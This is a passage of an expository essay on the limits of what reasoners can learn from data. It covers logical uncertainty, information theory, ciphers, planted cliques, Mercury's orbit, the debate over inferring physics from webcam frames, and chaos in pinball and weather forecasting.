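### How unfinished calculations affect ordinary evidence

Logical uncertainty matters outside mathematics because Bayes' rule uses the probability of the data under each hypothesis, which an agent may not have calculated. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent that does not know what a hypothesis predicts also does not know how much an observation supports it.

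Suppose somebody finds a slip of paper with six digits on it. She thinks the writer almost certainly chose them at random, but she gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that he copied them from pi, starting at the millionth decimal. If he chose at random, these six digits had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing. If he copied them from pi, their probability was either 1 or 0, but she can't tell which without calculating those digits of pi. Until she does, her best estimate of that probability is also about one in a million, so reading the slip does not change the odds that he copied them.

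She then calculates the digits of pi and finds that they match. The match multiplies the odds of copying by a million, from 1:999 to about 1,000:1. She had all the evidence when she picked up the slip, but she couldn't use it until she had worked out what one of her hypotheses predicted.

A new scientific theory can gain support when someone shows that it explains decades-old measurements. A perfect Bayesian could never gain confidence this way, because it would have compared the measurements with every possible theory when they first came in. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. Similarly, an eavesdropper may have enough information to determine the text of an encrypted message but be unable to work it out.

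### Questions that no general method can answer

Some logical questions remain open no matter how long an agent thinks. The classic example is the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly for every program and input.

Suppose there were such a program, H. A programmer could then use it to write another program, D. Given the text of any program, D uses H to determine whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong. This argument applies to every computable method, however sophisticated, so no such H can exist.

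Gödel's incompleteness theorem also rules out logical omniscience for computable reasoners. Demski and Garrabrant explain that, because of the theorem, no computable set of probabilities can be fully consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, such as one that includes ordinary arithmetic. They add that if an agent simply starts with a computable prior over mathematical statements and updates it on each new proof, its beliefs may swing wildly instead of approaching the truth. Logical induction avoids these swings, but its probabilities are consistent only in the limit.

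These theorems concern methods that work for all questions, but many particular questions are easy. If a program stops, an agent can find out by running it for long enough. Proving that a program never stops is harder but often possible. In 2024 an online collaboration completed a proof that established, for every five-state Turing machine (a very simple kind of idealised computer), whether it stops when started on a blank tape. Those that stop do so within 47,176,870 steps.

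The standard axioms of set theory cannot settle whether some larger machines ever stop. Programmers have designed one with fewer than 750 states that stops only if those axioms contradict one another. Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency, so if the standard axioms are consistent, mathematicians cannot use them to prove that the machine runs forever. They could add an axiom stating that the old ones are consistent, but they would need some reason to believe it, and there would be another machine that runs forever without the enlarged system being able to prove it.

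An agent can still have useful beliefs about such programs. Given a sequence of programs that never stop, a logical inductor (an agent that satisfies the criterion) learns to give almost no probability to their stopping within any number of steps set by a computable rule. If the axioms cannot prove that a particular program runs forever, the agent never entirely rules out its stopping eventually, but someone with a deadline usually cares only whether it will stop in time. Garrabrant and colleagues take this to support a common view among computer scientists, that accurate beliefs about many well-behaved programs are possible even though no method works for all programs.

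### Answers that are out of physical reach

Other questions have a known method of solution that would need more computing than the universe can provide. One example is finding the digit of pi at position 10¹⁰⁰. A program that would eventually find it is easy to write, but by 2025 the record for calculating pi had only passed 300 trillion (3 × 10¹⁴) digits.

In 2002 the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that the observable universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ basic operations since the Big Bang, and that its matter and radiation can store about 10⁹⁰ bits. The fastest methods for calculating the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi also produce all the earlier digits, which would not fit in that memory. Known methods for finding a single decimal digit need very little memory, but their running time grows roughly with the square of the digit's position, so the 10¹⁰⁰th digit would take something like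 10²⁰⁰ operations.

Unless someone finds a much better method, every possible reasoner should give a 7 at that position a probability of about 10%. Even this figure is empirical, because nobody has proved that sevens make up a tenth of the digits of pi in the long run. Although the digit is fixed, it is as unpredictable in practice as the decay of a nucleus, which can at least be observed eventually.

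The limit depends on the best known method, and people sometimes find better ones. Mathematicians had long generally assumed that finding a distant digit of pi meant calculating all the earlier ones, but in 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered a formula that gives individual binary digits directly, in a time that grows only slightly faster than the digit's position. If someone found an equally fast method for decimal digits, the digit at position 10¹⁰⁰ would take somewhat more than 10¹⁰⁰ operations, which is within Lloyd's limit. But if every star in the observable universe had had a computer beside it performing a billion billion operations a second since the Big Bang, together they would have completed fewer than 10⁶⁰ operations.

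## How much a better reasoner can learn from the same data

An agent can work out a digit of pi by calculation alone, but it can learn a fact about the world, such as the bend of a coin or the contents of a letter, only if that fact has left some trace in its data. Information theory limits how much the agent can get from that trace, however much it thinks.

### A ceiling that no calculation can raise

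Write Y for the fact in question, X for the data and t(X) for the result of any calculation on the data. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the limit, known as the data-processing inequality:

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

The result t(X) of a calculation on data X cannot carry more information about Y than X does. Anyone who has X can compute t(X), so t(X) adds no information about Y beyond what X contains. This holds whether the calculation is a single sum or a thousand years of scientific debate. One toss of the coin from the drawer carries 0.278 bits about which coin it is, and no analysis of that toss can yield more.

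The limit applies to an agent with given background knowledge, and someone who starts with more knowledge can learn more from the same data. For example, when the sensor reports that two coins match, a person who has already seen one coin learns a full bit about the other, while a person who has seen neither learns nothing about either coin individually. But the first person had to look at a coin to gain that advantage.

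Suppose someone must decide whether a coin lands heads 50% or 51% of the time, with at most a 1% chance of error in either case. In 54,100 tosses, a fair coin gives 27,050 heads on average and a 51% coin gives 27,591. The standard deviation is about 116 in both cases. The halfway mark, 27,320 heads, is 2.33 standard deviations from each average, so the count falls on the wrong side of it by chance about 1% of the time. With fewer tosses, errors are more common.

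A more intelligent reasoner could not tell the two coins apart more reliably than someone who counts the heads. For a fixed number of tosses, the order is irrelevant, because any two sequences with the same number of heads favour one coin over the other by the same factor. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that if a test chooses between the coins by whether this factor exceeds a cutoff, no other test on the same number of tosses can make fewer errors of one kind without making more of the other.

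An agent can use fewer tosses only by stopping early when the results happen to be clear. If it stops as soon as the odds reach 99 to 1, it needs about 22,500 tosses on average, though sometimes many more, and no method with the same error rates has a lower average. Smaller differences take many more tosses to detect. Telling 50% from 50.1% takes about 5.4 million tosses, while 13 are enough to tell the 20% coin from the 80% coin.

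### Information that a limited reader can use

Counting heads is so easy that the child reaches the ceiling. With most data, people and machines start well below it, and thinking can bring them closer. Xu and colleagues measure how far a particular kind of reader can get. They fix a set V of predictors, such as all neural networks of a certain design, and define the usable information in X about Y as:

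I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in the set can achieve with access to X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without it. If the set contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If the predictors are limited but can still learn how often each outcome occurs, usable information is less than or equal to mutual information.

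A staircase light has a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and it is on when the two are in opposite positions. If all four combinations are equally common, the positions carry 1 bit of information about the light. Suppose a predictor can only assign points to each switch's position, add them up and convert the total into a probability. Neither switch alone helps predict the light, so the best such predictor always answers 50%, and the usable information is zero. Adding a column that records whether the positions differ raises the usable information to 1 bit, even though that column is calculated entirely from the existing ones.

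Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Data Checklist*, because the calculation creates no information and only makes existing information easier to use. Both groups agree that the inequality holds for mutual information, which was 1 bit throughout, and fails for usable information.

Zhang and colleagues also measured usable information in practice. In one well-known collection of sentence pairs, the task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A small language model could use 0.969 bits of information from the full text. It could still use 0.289 bits when it saw only the words the two sentences shared, though those words should not be enough to judge how the sentences' meanings relate.

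Two readers can also get different amounts of information from the same text. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) studied more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. They had one language model decide whether to select a product and measured how well another model could predict that decision from the listing. Listings from after ChatGPT's release gave the predicting model 0.143 bits more usable information about the decision than earlier listings did, but a study with human readers found little or no change in how much information people could use.

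### A message that is hidden and a message that is absent

Ciphers illustrate the difference between data that are hard to interpret and data that contain nothing to find. RSA, a widely used cipher, is secure only because breaking it requires a hard calculation. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, publishes their product N along with an exponent e, and keeps the primes secret. The sender writes the message as a number m, raises it to the power e, and sends the remainder after dividing by N.

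With the primes 3 and 11 and the exponent 3, the message 4 becomes 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33. An eavesdropper who sees 31 can try every number from 0 to 32 and will find that only 4 produces it. Real systems mix random padding into the message so that nobody can identify it by testing a few likely messages, but the ciphertext still determines the message.

N is hard to factor because it is so large. In 2020 a team factored a 250-digit number, using about 2,700 years of processor time spread over many machines. N is often 617 digits long, and the best known method for ordinary computers would take many millions of years to factor a number that size. But nobody has proved that a fast method doesn't exist, and in 1994 Peter Shor found one for quantum computers, although it needs a much larger machine than anyone had built at the time. A better reasoner might therefore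 be able to read an RSA message without any new data.

No amount of calculation helps an eavesdropper decipher a message encrypted with a one-time pad. The sender and recipient share a secret key, a random string as long as the message, and use it only once. To send a single bit, say 1 for "attack" and 0 for "retreat", the sender flips the bit if the key is 1 and keeps it if the key is 0. The ciphertext is then equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the order was, so by Bayes' rule, seeing it does not change the eavesdropper's beliefs about the order.

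The same is true of longer messages. For any ciphertext, one key turns it into "attack at dawn" and another, equally likely, turns it into "attack at dusk". An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could list every possible text of that length, but the ciphertext would give no reason to prefer one to another. The table shows the bits of information about the order when "attack" and "retreat" are equally likely.

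| What the eavesdropper has | Information about the order | Usable with known methods |
|---|---|---|
| The RSA ciphertext and the public numbers | 1 | About 0 |
| The same, plus the secret primes | 1 | 1 |
| The one-time pad ciphertext | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus the key | 1 | 1 |

Xu and colleagues write that perfect secrecy is essentially impossible against an adversary with unlimited computing power. This is true of ciphers with short keys, but not of the one-time pad, because its key is as long as the message. A 128-bit key allows at most 2¹²⁸ ways of decoding a ciphertext. So few strings of letters make sense in English that, for a message of 60 letters or more, probably only the right key produces any sensible English.

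Even a one-time pad can be broken if its key is reused. In the 1940s a Soviet supplier printed some pages of key twice, and American codebreakers read parts of the messages that shared them. Comparing two ciphertexts made with the same key cancels out the key and leaves a combination of the two texts. The codebreakers' skill mattered because the repeated pages had left information about the messages in the ciphertexts.

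### Finding a hidden group in a network

Statisticians face a problem like the eavesdropper's when data contain a pattern that is hard to find. In one example, there are 10,000 people, and a separate coin toss decides whether each pair know each other. Somebody then secretly picks a group and introduces all its members to one another. Computer scientists call finding the group the planted clique problem, where a clique is a group whose members all know each other.

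Cliques also arise by chance, but in a network of this size the largest has only about 21 members, and the odds against a chance clique of 30 are more than 10⁴³ to 1. A reasoner with unlimited time could therefore find a hidden group of 30 by checking every set of 30 people, of which there are more than 10⁸⁷.

Faster methods use simpler statistics that the group affects, such as the number of people each person knows. Without a hidden group, each person knows about 5,000 others, with a standard deviation of 50. Belonging to a hidden group of 30 adds only about 15 acquaintances, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Belonging to a group of 100 adds about 50, or one standard deviation. That is still weak evidence about any one person, but a method that combines the evidence from the whole network can find the group.

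*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) describes a new way to combine information about who knows whom to find a hidden group. The method gives each pair of people +1 if they know each other and −1 if they don't. It takes a small pattern of pairs, such as a chain or a branching tree, multiplies the numbers along it, and adds up the products for every place in the network where the pattern fits. In a random network, the positive and negative products nearly cancel. Inside the hidden group, where everyone knows everyone else, every product is +1, so the total is higher.

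A method that adds up the products for tree-shaped patterns can detect groups larger than about 0.61√n among n people, the same limit as the best earlier method of comparable speed. Kunisky and Mao also include patterns with some loops. There are many more of these than trees, which lowers the limit to 0.332√n, and a shortcut based on fast matrix multiplication keeps the calculation manageable. The table gives the approximate size of the smallest group each method can detect. The formulas behind these sizes become exact only for very large networks.

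| Method | Among 10,000 people | Among 1,000,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every possible group | 27 | 40 |
| Patterns with loops (2026) | 33 | 332 |
| Message passing, in which estimates spread between neighbours (2015) | 61 | 607 |
| Largest eigenvalue, a measure of the strongest overall pattern | 100 | 1,000 |

For 10,000 people, the fast methods do nearly as well as the exhaustive search. The gap is much larger for a million people, because the square root of n grows much faster than its logarithm. More computing time narrows the gap, but a great deal is needed. By Kunisky and Mao's figures, finding a group of 76 among a million people would take very roughly 10²⁵ operations, or half a year on a machine that performs a billion billion a second.

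In 1998, Noga Alon, Michael Krivelevich and Benny Sudakov proved that a basic method could find a clique of 10,000 among a million people. The data in this problem have not changed since, but mathematicians have lowered that number to 332 purely by thinking. A better reasoner might get closer to 40, but no reasoner could reliably find cliques much smaller than that, because cliques of that size also arise by chance.

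Nobody knows whether a fast method could come close to 40. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) surveys the evidence that none can. All methods based on a broad class of simple formulas, such as counting the triangles in a network, provably fail when the group is much smaller than √n. These methods usually do as well as the best known fast methods on such problems, so Wein thinks a fast method would need a major breakthrough or may be impossible. A proof that no fast method exists would settle the P versus NP problem, a famous open question in mathematics.

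### Mercury's orbit and the missing theory

A network search starts from a clear description of what to look for. Scientists often have to invent that description, and data can remain unexplained for decades until someone invents it.

The perihelion of Mercury's elliptical orbit, the point closest to the Sun, slowly moves around the Sun. According to *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found in 1859 that it was moving 38 arcseconds per century faster than predicted (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1882 Simon Newcomb raised the discrepancy to 43 arcseconds. At that rate, the unexplained motion alone would take about three million years to carry the perihelion once around the Sun.

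*The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) gives a modern version of the calculation. Astronomers on Earth see the perihelion advance by 5,599.7 arcseconds per century. The slow wobble of the Earth's axis accounts for 5,025.6 of them and the pull of the other planets for 531.5, which leaves 42.6, with an uncertainty of about 0.9.

Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. This was a reasonable guess, because he had used the same kind of reasoning in 1846 to predict Neptune's position to within one degree. Astronomers searched for Vulcan but never found it. The astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. That fitted Mercury but made the predictions for other planets less accurate.

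On 18 November 1915, Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, produced the missing advance. In each orbit, it adds an angle of:

6πGM / (c²p)

Here GM/c² depends only on the Sun's mass, the strength of gravity and the speed of light, and equals 1.48 kilometres. The length p describes the size and shape of the orbit and is 55.5 million kilometres for Mercury. The formula gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 43.0 per century. Hall had chosen his exponent to fit Mercury, but Einstein's formula has no adjustable number.

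That makes the old measurement strong evidence for the new theory, even though astronomers had already known of the anomaly for 56 years. Suppose a rival theory had an adjustable number that could have produced any advance from 0 to 100 arcseconds, all equally likely beforehand. On Berche and Medina's figures, the measured remainder favours general relativity over it by about 38 to 1.

Einstein might have finished sooner if he had made fewer mistakes. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) describes how he and his friend Michele Besso tested a draft of the theory in 1913. They first calculated an advance of Mercury's perihelion of 1,821 arcseconds, because they used a mass for the Sun that was ten times too large and the formula squares that mass. The correct figure for the draft was 18, less than half of what they needed, but Einstein kept working on the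 draft.

Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, thinks that another mistake encouraged Einstein. He wanted the draft to treat a rotating frame of reference as equivalent to a gravitational field. When he checked this in 1913, he made several errors, including a wrong sign, and got the answer he hoped for. He discovered the mistake in the autumn of 1915 and soon abandoned the draft. A more careful reasoner could have seen the problem two years earlier with no new data.

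It is less likely that any reasoner could have reached general relativity in 1859, because Mercury's orbit alone was equally consistent with an unseen planet, Vulcan. Einstein wanted a theory of gravity that agreed with special relativity, his 1905 theory of space and time. As *Testing gravity with the two-body problem* (2020) explains, he did not set out to explain an odd measurement. Special relativity drew on decades of work on light and electricity that had hardly begun when Le Verrier announced the anomaly.

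Choosing between some rival theories also required new observations. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had a simpler theory which, like Einstein's draft, failed to explain Mercury's orbit. Weinstein notes that no evidence available then could decide between the two. Nordström's theory predicted that starlight passing close to the Sun would not bend, while Einstein's draft predicted a bend of 0.83 arcseconds and his final theory predicted 1.7. Astronomers first measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919, and their results favoured the final theory.

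### What a few frames of video contain

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky believes that scientists, even Einstein, learn only a tiny part of what they could from their data. His 2008 story "That Alien Message" is set in a world where geniuses are common and unknown senders transmit pictures by making stars flicker. A new picture of about four million bits arrives every ten years. Scientists infer from the first picture that it may show objects in a space with extra dimensions. The second picture rules out the main rival theory, and after the third they have to revise their equations of motion.

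Yudkowsky then claims that in our own world, an ideal Bayesian reasoner watching webcam video of a falling apple would have general relativity among its hypotheses after three frames, although it might still prefer Newton's theory. *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, describes a large team of experts inferring a more modest result, something like Galileo's law of falling bodies, from one or two frames.

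The computational physicist who writes as titotal disputed the claim about general relativity in a 2023 post, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity ...?* Part of the disagreement is about what the claim means. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner gives some probability to every theory that a computer could simulate, including general relativity, before it sees any video. titotal argues against a stronger claim, that the video would make general relativity reasonably likely.

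By the data-processing inequality, a reasoner can't extract more information about gravity from the pictures than they contain, and most of their bits describe things like the colour of the apple's skin. Counting all the bits ignores this, and so seems to favour Yudkowsky. An uncompressed colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels takes up 24 million bits, while according to one reply to titotal, Yudkowsky estimated that the laws of physics would fit into about 500. Each bit of evidence can at best halve the remaining possibilities on average, so 500 well-chosen bits could be enough to identify the laws.

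At 30 frames a second, an apple that starts from rest has fallen about 5 millimetres by the second frame and 22 by the third. Any three positions fit some constant acceleration perfectly, so a fourth frame is needed to test whether the acceleration is constant. The video also has no built-in scale, so a reasoner with no other knowledge could not convert pixels into metres. General relativity would change the distance fallen by roughly one part in a billion, or less than the width of an atom.

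The frames also don't show that masses attract each other, the main idea of Newton's theory. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would move towards each other by less than a thousandth of an atom's width in that time. titotal's figure for their acceleration is about ten times too small, but even the correct acceleration is far too small to measure with a webcam. As titotal points out, the same fall would occur inside an accelerating spaceship, or in a world where the ground pulls on everything equally. To explain the fall by the attraction between masses, the reasoner would have to assume an enormous body outside the picture.

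If several theories predict the same frames, Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged, as it did for the learner who could take readings only at place A. The dispute is therefore about the prior. The ideal reasoner in Yudkowsky's argument uses Solomonoff induction, which gives each possible program a prior weight that halves with every extra bit of length. If general relativity took 50 more bits to write than Newton's theory, it would start at odds of about a million billion to one against and stay there.

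Nobody has measured that difference. One reply argued that general relativity may be about as short as Newton's theory for a mind that finds curved spaces as natural as flat ones, and that people confuse how hard a theory is to compute with how long it takes to write down. titotal accepted that general relativity could count as the simplest theory for someone who knew everything Einstein knew, including the behaviour of light, but not for a reasoner that had seen only three pictures.

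Other replies argued that a picture of apples and grass is indirect evidence for laws of physics that allow chemistry and life. A reasoner that could work out which laws allow apples would therefore learn more than it could from the apple's motion alone. titotal objects that pictures can be artificial. The post's own images of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither theory of gravity. Defenders of the claim answer that such programs are more complicated than the laws of physics, and that their designers copied real apples.

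Even if the frames and the prior together favoured the right theory, a reasoner would still have to find it. Solomonoff induction is not computable. Checking every string of 500 bits is also impossible, because there are about 10¹⁵⁰ of them, far more than the 10¹²⁰ operations that Lloyd estimated the observable universe could have performed. A real reasoner would need shortcuts like Einstein's, which came from other experiments.

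The characters in Yudkowsky's story also get more data before they do anything impressive. They gain access to the senders' computer network and read the senders' physics papers, which report experimental results that nobody could have worked out from the frames. The story is therefore a better argument for how much a fast thinker could learn from a scientific library than for how much it could learn from three frames.

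### Choosing what to observe

In 1798 Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between lead balls, which cannot be worked out from watching apples fall. He hung a rod with a small lead ball at each end from a thin wire, placed heavy lead balls nearby, and enclosed the apparatus to keep out draughts. A reasoner can learn far more from a well-chosen observation than from analysing a poor one, and better reasoning helps with the choice.

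Suppose a factory makes identical seals that hold up to some pressure between 0 and 1,000 kilopascals and leak above it. Engineers want to find that limit to within one kilopascal, using a new seal for each test. They can test first at 500, then at 750 if the seal holds or 250 if it leaks. Testing the midpoint each time halves the remaining range, so after ten tests it is 1,000/1,024, or just under one kilopascal.

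Now suppose that the engineers have only records of seals that met random pressures in use. With 1,000 records, the gap between the highest pressure that a seal survived and the lowest at which one leaked is about two kilopascals on average. The middle of that gap is typically within a kilopascal of the limit, so about 1,000 random results locate the limit as precisely as ten chosen ones. To locate it to one part in a million, the engineers would need about a million random results or 20 chosen ones.

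A test in the middle of the remaining range always yields 1 bit, because both results are equally likely. The thousandth random test has only about a 0.2% chance of falling inside the remaining gap, and if it falls outside, the engineers could have predicted its result. The advantage of choosing tests doesn't conflict with the data-processing inequality, which limits what an agent can get from data it already has.

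Errors make even well-chosen tests less informative. If each test gives the wrong result 10% of the time, it yields at most 0.531 bits, so the engineers would have to run at least 19 tests on average to get the ten or so bits they need. In some problems, there is no better test to choose. For example, every toss of the 50% or 51% coin is equally informative to an agent that can only watch.

The halving method also requires waiting for each result before choosing the next test. If testing a seal takes a month, ten tests in a row take ten months, even for a reasoner that plans each one instantly. Engineers could instead finish in one month by running 999 tests simultaneously at evenly spaced pressures. They could also finish in two months with 62 tests, by running 31 in the first month and using another 31 to divide the remaining range in the second.

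Engineers who choose tests this way assume that the seals have a single limit. Suppose the main limit is 700 kilopascals, but vibration also makes the seals leak between 200 and 210. The engineers would test at 500, 750, 625 and so on towards 700, and would never try a pressure near 200. But among 1,000 random records, about ten would fall in that lower range and show the leaks.

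## Chaotic systems and unpredictable opponents

The engineers who tested seals could locate a pressure limit to one part in a million with 20 well-chosen tests. Measuring a pinball's position that accurately would let a player predict only its next few bounces, because its motion is chaotic. A small error in the starting position grows by a roughly constant factor per unit of time until it is as large as the range of possible positions.

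If the starting error is ε and the growth rate is λ, the error after a time t is ε × e^(λt). A forecaster who can tolerate errors up to some size Δ therefore has a prediction horizon of:

T = ln(Δ / ε) / λ

The forecast horizon of a chaotic system grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so each thousandfold improvement in measurement adds the same amount of time. A coin in flight is much easier to predict, because an error in its measured spin rate causes an error in its predicted angle that grows only in proportion to time. Measuring the spin twice as accurately lets the forecaster predict about twice as many turns.

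### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, calculates the horizon for a simplified pinball table. Three disks, each 2 centimetres in radius, sit at the corners of a triangle, with 5-centimetre gaps between the disks. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball bounces off the disks without losing speed.

Imagine two balls heading for a disk of radius R on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. They hit the disk at slightly different points, where its surface faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least d/R (in radians). Reflection doubles the difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. By the time they have crossed a gap of length L to the next disk, they are at least this far apart:

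d × 2L/R = d × (2 × 5)/2 = 5d

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. Twelve bounces multiply it by at least 244 million, enough to turn an error the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) into 2.4 centimetres. One ball could then hit the middle of a disk while the other missed it completely. The table shows how many bounces different starting errors take to reach 2 centimetres if each bounce multiplies them by exactly five.

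| Starting error | Bounces |
|---|---|
| A tenth of a millimetre | 3.3 |
| A ten-thousandth of a millimetre | 7.6 |
| The width of an atom | 11.9 |
| A thousandth of the width of an atom | 16.2 |

Each row requires measurements 1,000 times more precise than the row above and adds 4.3 bounces. Every extra bounce requires another 2.3 bits of information about the starting position.

Heninger treats the width of an atom as the finest precision that quantum mechanics allows, but the uncertainty principle allows finer precision for an object as heavy as a pinball. Under that principle, an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second would be predictable for roughly 22 bounces, although the heat vibrations of the atoms in the ball and disks would lower the limit. Because the error grows exponentially, even a precision limit millions of times finer adds only about ten bounces. Heninger expects that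 a superintelligence could predict the ball after eight bounces better than people can, by designing better cameras or more precise tables, but that it would soon reach the same limit.

### A better model or better measurements

The rules of this pinball table are simple and exactly known, so a forecaster gains nothing from a better theory. In most other cases, the forecaster's model is also slightly wrong, so each step of the calculation adds a new error that grows like the earlier ones.

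Suppose a player knows the ball's starting position to within the width of an atom, but the player's simulation misplaces each bounce by a thousandth of a millimetre. The accumulated error reaches 2 centimetres after seven bounces. A perfect simulation would extend the horizon to 12 bounces, and the player could perfect it by thinking if the existing data were good enough to reveal the mistake. Beyond 12 bounces, only a more accurate estimate of the starting position would help. The player can improve that by thinking too, for example by combining many frames of video, but only until the player has used all the information in them.

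Weather forecasting is a test of what a better model can add. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a conventional model, which solves the equations of physics, alongside a neural network trained on decades of past weather. Both start from the same estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the network's errors are 5 to 15% lower for most variables in forecasts up to 15 days ahead. For rain and snow, the improvement gives up to one extra day of warning.

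ECMWF also found that the network tends to underestimate the strength of tropical cyclones. Networks trained to minimise average error often produce smoothed forecasts, which can lower the measured error without making them more useful. AlphaGalileo's *Significant update to ECMWF's key forecasting systems* (2026) announced upgrades to both systems from 12 May 2026, so the comparison describes earlier versions.

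*GraphCast* (2022) introduced a network that beat the most accurate conventional single forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day global forecast in under a minute.

Better measurements would probably extend forecasts further. Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting the error in a forecast's starting conditions by 90% would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days (reported in Vonich and Hakim, 2025, *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*).

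### Why weather may have a final limit

In 1969 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that there is a limit to how far ahead the weather can be forecast, even in principle, however much measurements improve. If the atmosphere behaved like the pinball table, there would be no such limit, because each tenfold improvement in measurement would add the same number of days to the forecast. But the atmosphere contains motions of every size, from gusts to weather systems thousands of kilometres across, and errors grow faster in the smaller ones, then spread to larger and larger ones.

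Suppose an error takes five days to spread from motions 1,000 kilometres across to motions twice as large. In a common theory of turbulence, each step at half the size takes 63% as long, so the step from 500 to 1,000 kilometres takes 3.1 days and the one before it takes 2.0. The steps add up to no more than 13.5 days, however small the scale at which the error starts. The five largest steps take 12.2 of those days, so a forecaster who already observed motions down to about 60 kilometres across perfectly would gain little more than a day by observing everything smaller.

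Meteorologists often call this the butterfly effect, although many people use the name for any kind of chaos. They disagree about who first estimated the limit at two weeks. Vonich and Hakim trace the estimate to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks.

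Modern simulations support the idea of a limit but give different figures for it. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran a physics-based model from slightly different starting states and measured how long the forecasts took to drift apart by a set amount. The starting differences ranged from today's level of uncertainty down to a thousandth of it. Reducing them to a tenth of today's level steadily lengthened this time, but further reductions helped less and less, and it levelled off at 12 to 13 days. Vonich and Hakim cite other simulations in which errors stop growing only after 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them. All these figures come from models, because nobody can rerun the real atmosphere from a slightly different starting state.

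### Weather networks that lack the butterfly effect

Machine-learned models can forecast well without reproducing this limit. Selz and Craig (2023) tested one, Pangu-Weather, in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* They started several forecasts with differences a thousandth the size of today's uncertainty. After three days, the energy of the wind differences between the forecasts had grown by a factor of only 3.1. In the physics-based model it was about 100,000 times higher. When they started with differences as large as today's uncertainty, the two models mostly agreed.

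Selz and Craig (2026) tested six machine-learned models, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some, errors grew at the same rate however small they were, so the horizon followed the pinball formula and had no final limit. GraphCast and a partly physics-based model, NeuralGCM, seemed to have a limit of 15 to 17 days, but it came from rounding errors and other numerical noise. NeuralGCM's noise disappeared when they ran it on a different type of processor.

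Newer networks produce a range of possible forecasts instead of one. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four of these and concluded that they also reproduce the fast early growth of small errors poorly. The clearest case was the version of NeuralGCM that produces many forecasts, whose small-scale differences began at less than a tenth of the conventional model's level and did not catch up. The other three began with about as much small-scale variation as the conventional model, which left little room for growth.

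*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the networks both forecast well and lack the butterfly effect because their training data leave out small, fast motions. The networks still learn the average effect of those motions on large weather systems, but they do not have to simulate the motions, so they avoid the errors that would grow from simulating them.

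To test this, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used a simple set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of the same design on data that varied in completeness. Networks trained on the complete data reproduced the rapid growth of small errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained only on the slow variables at widely spaced times.

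This is consistent with the rule that an extra variable never increases uncertainty on average, because the rule applies only to a forecaster who can ignore the variable when it doesn't help. A network that must predict every fast variable at every step can't ignore them, and its errors on them make its predictions of the slow variables less accurate.

Pangu-Weather shows a similar pattern. Its four networks predict 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours ahead and make longer forecasts by running repeatedly on their own output. Forecasts from the 24-hour network stayed useful for 9.3 days, but those from the one-hour network stayed useful for only 2.0. This is weaker evidence, because the one-hour network has to run 24 times to cover a single day, so its own errors have more chances to accumulate. The one-hour network also generated more small-scale variation than real weather data contain.

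Selz and Craig also blame the training data, but for a different reason. Records of past weather are estimates, and their errors are about 1,000 times larger than the tiny differences in the tests, so a network cannot learn from the records how such tiny differences grow. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same weakness in networks trained on simulated weather, which contains no such errors. That favours Hassanzadeh and colleagues' explanation, though both problems could contribute. Selz and Craig see no sign so far that the missing butterfly effect harms everyday forecasts, since the starting errors in today's forecasts are large enough to grow in the way the networks have learned.

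### Fitting the start to the weather that followed

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to challenge the two-week limit. For each of 732 starting times, two on each day of 2020, they ran a forecast from the standard estimate of the atmosphere's state and compared the result with the weather that followed. They then calculated how changing each starting value would reduce the error, adjusted the values slightly and repeated the process many times.

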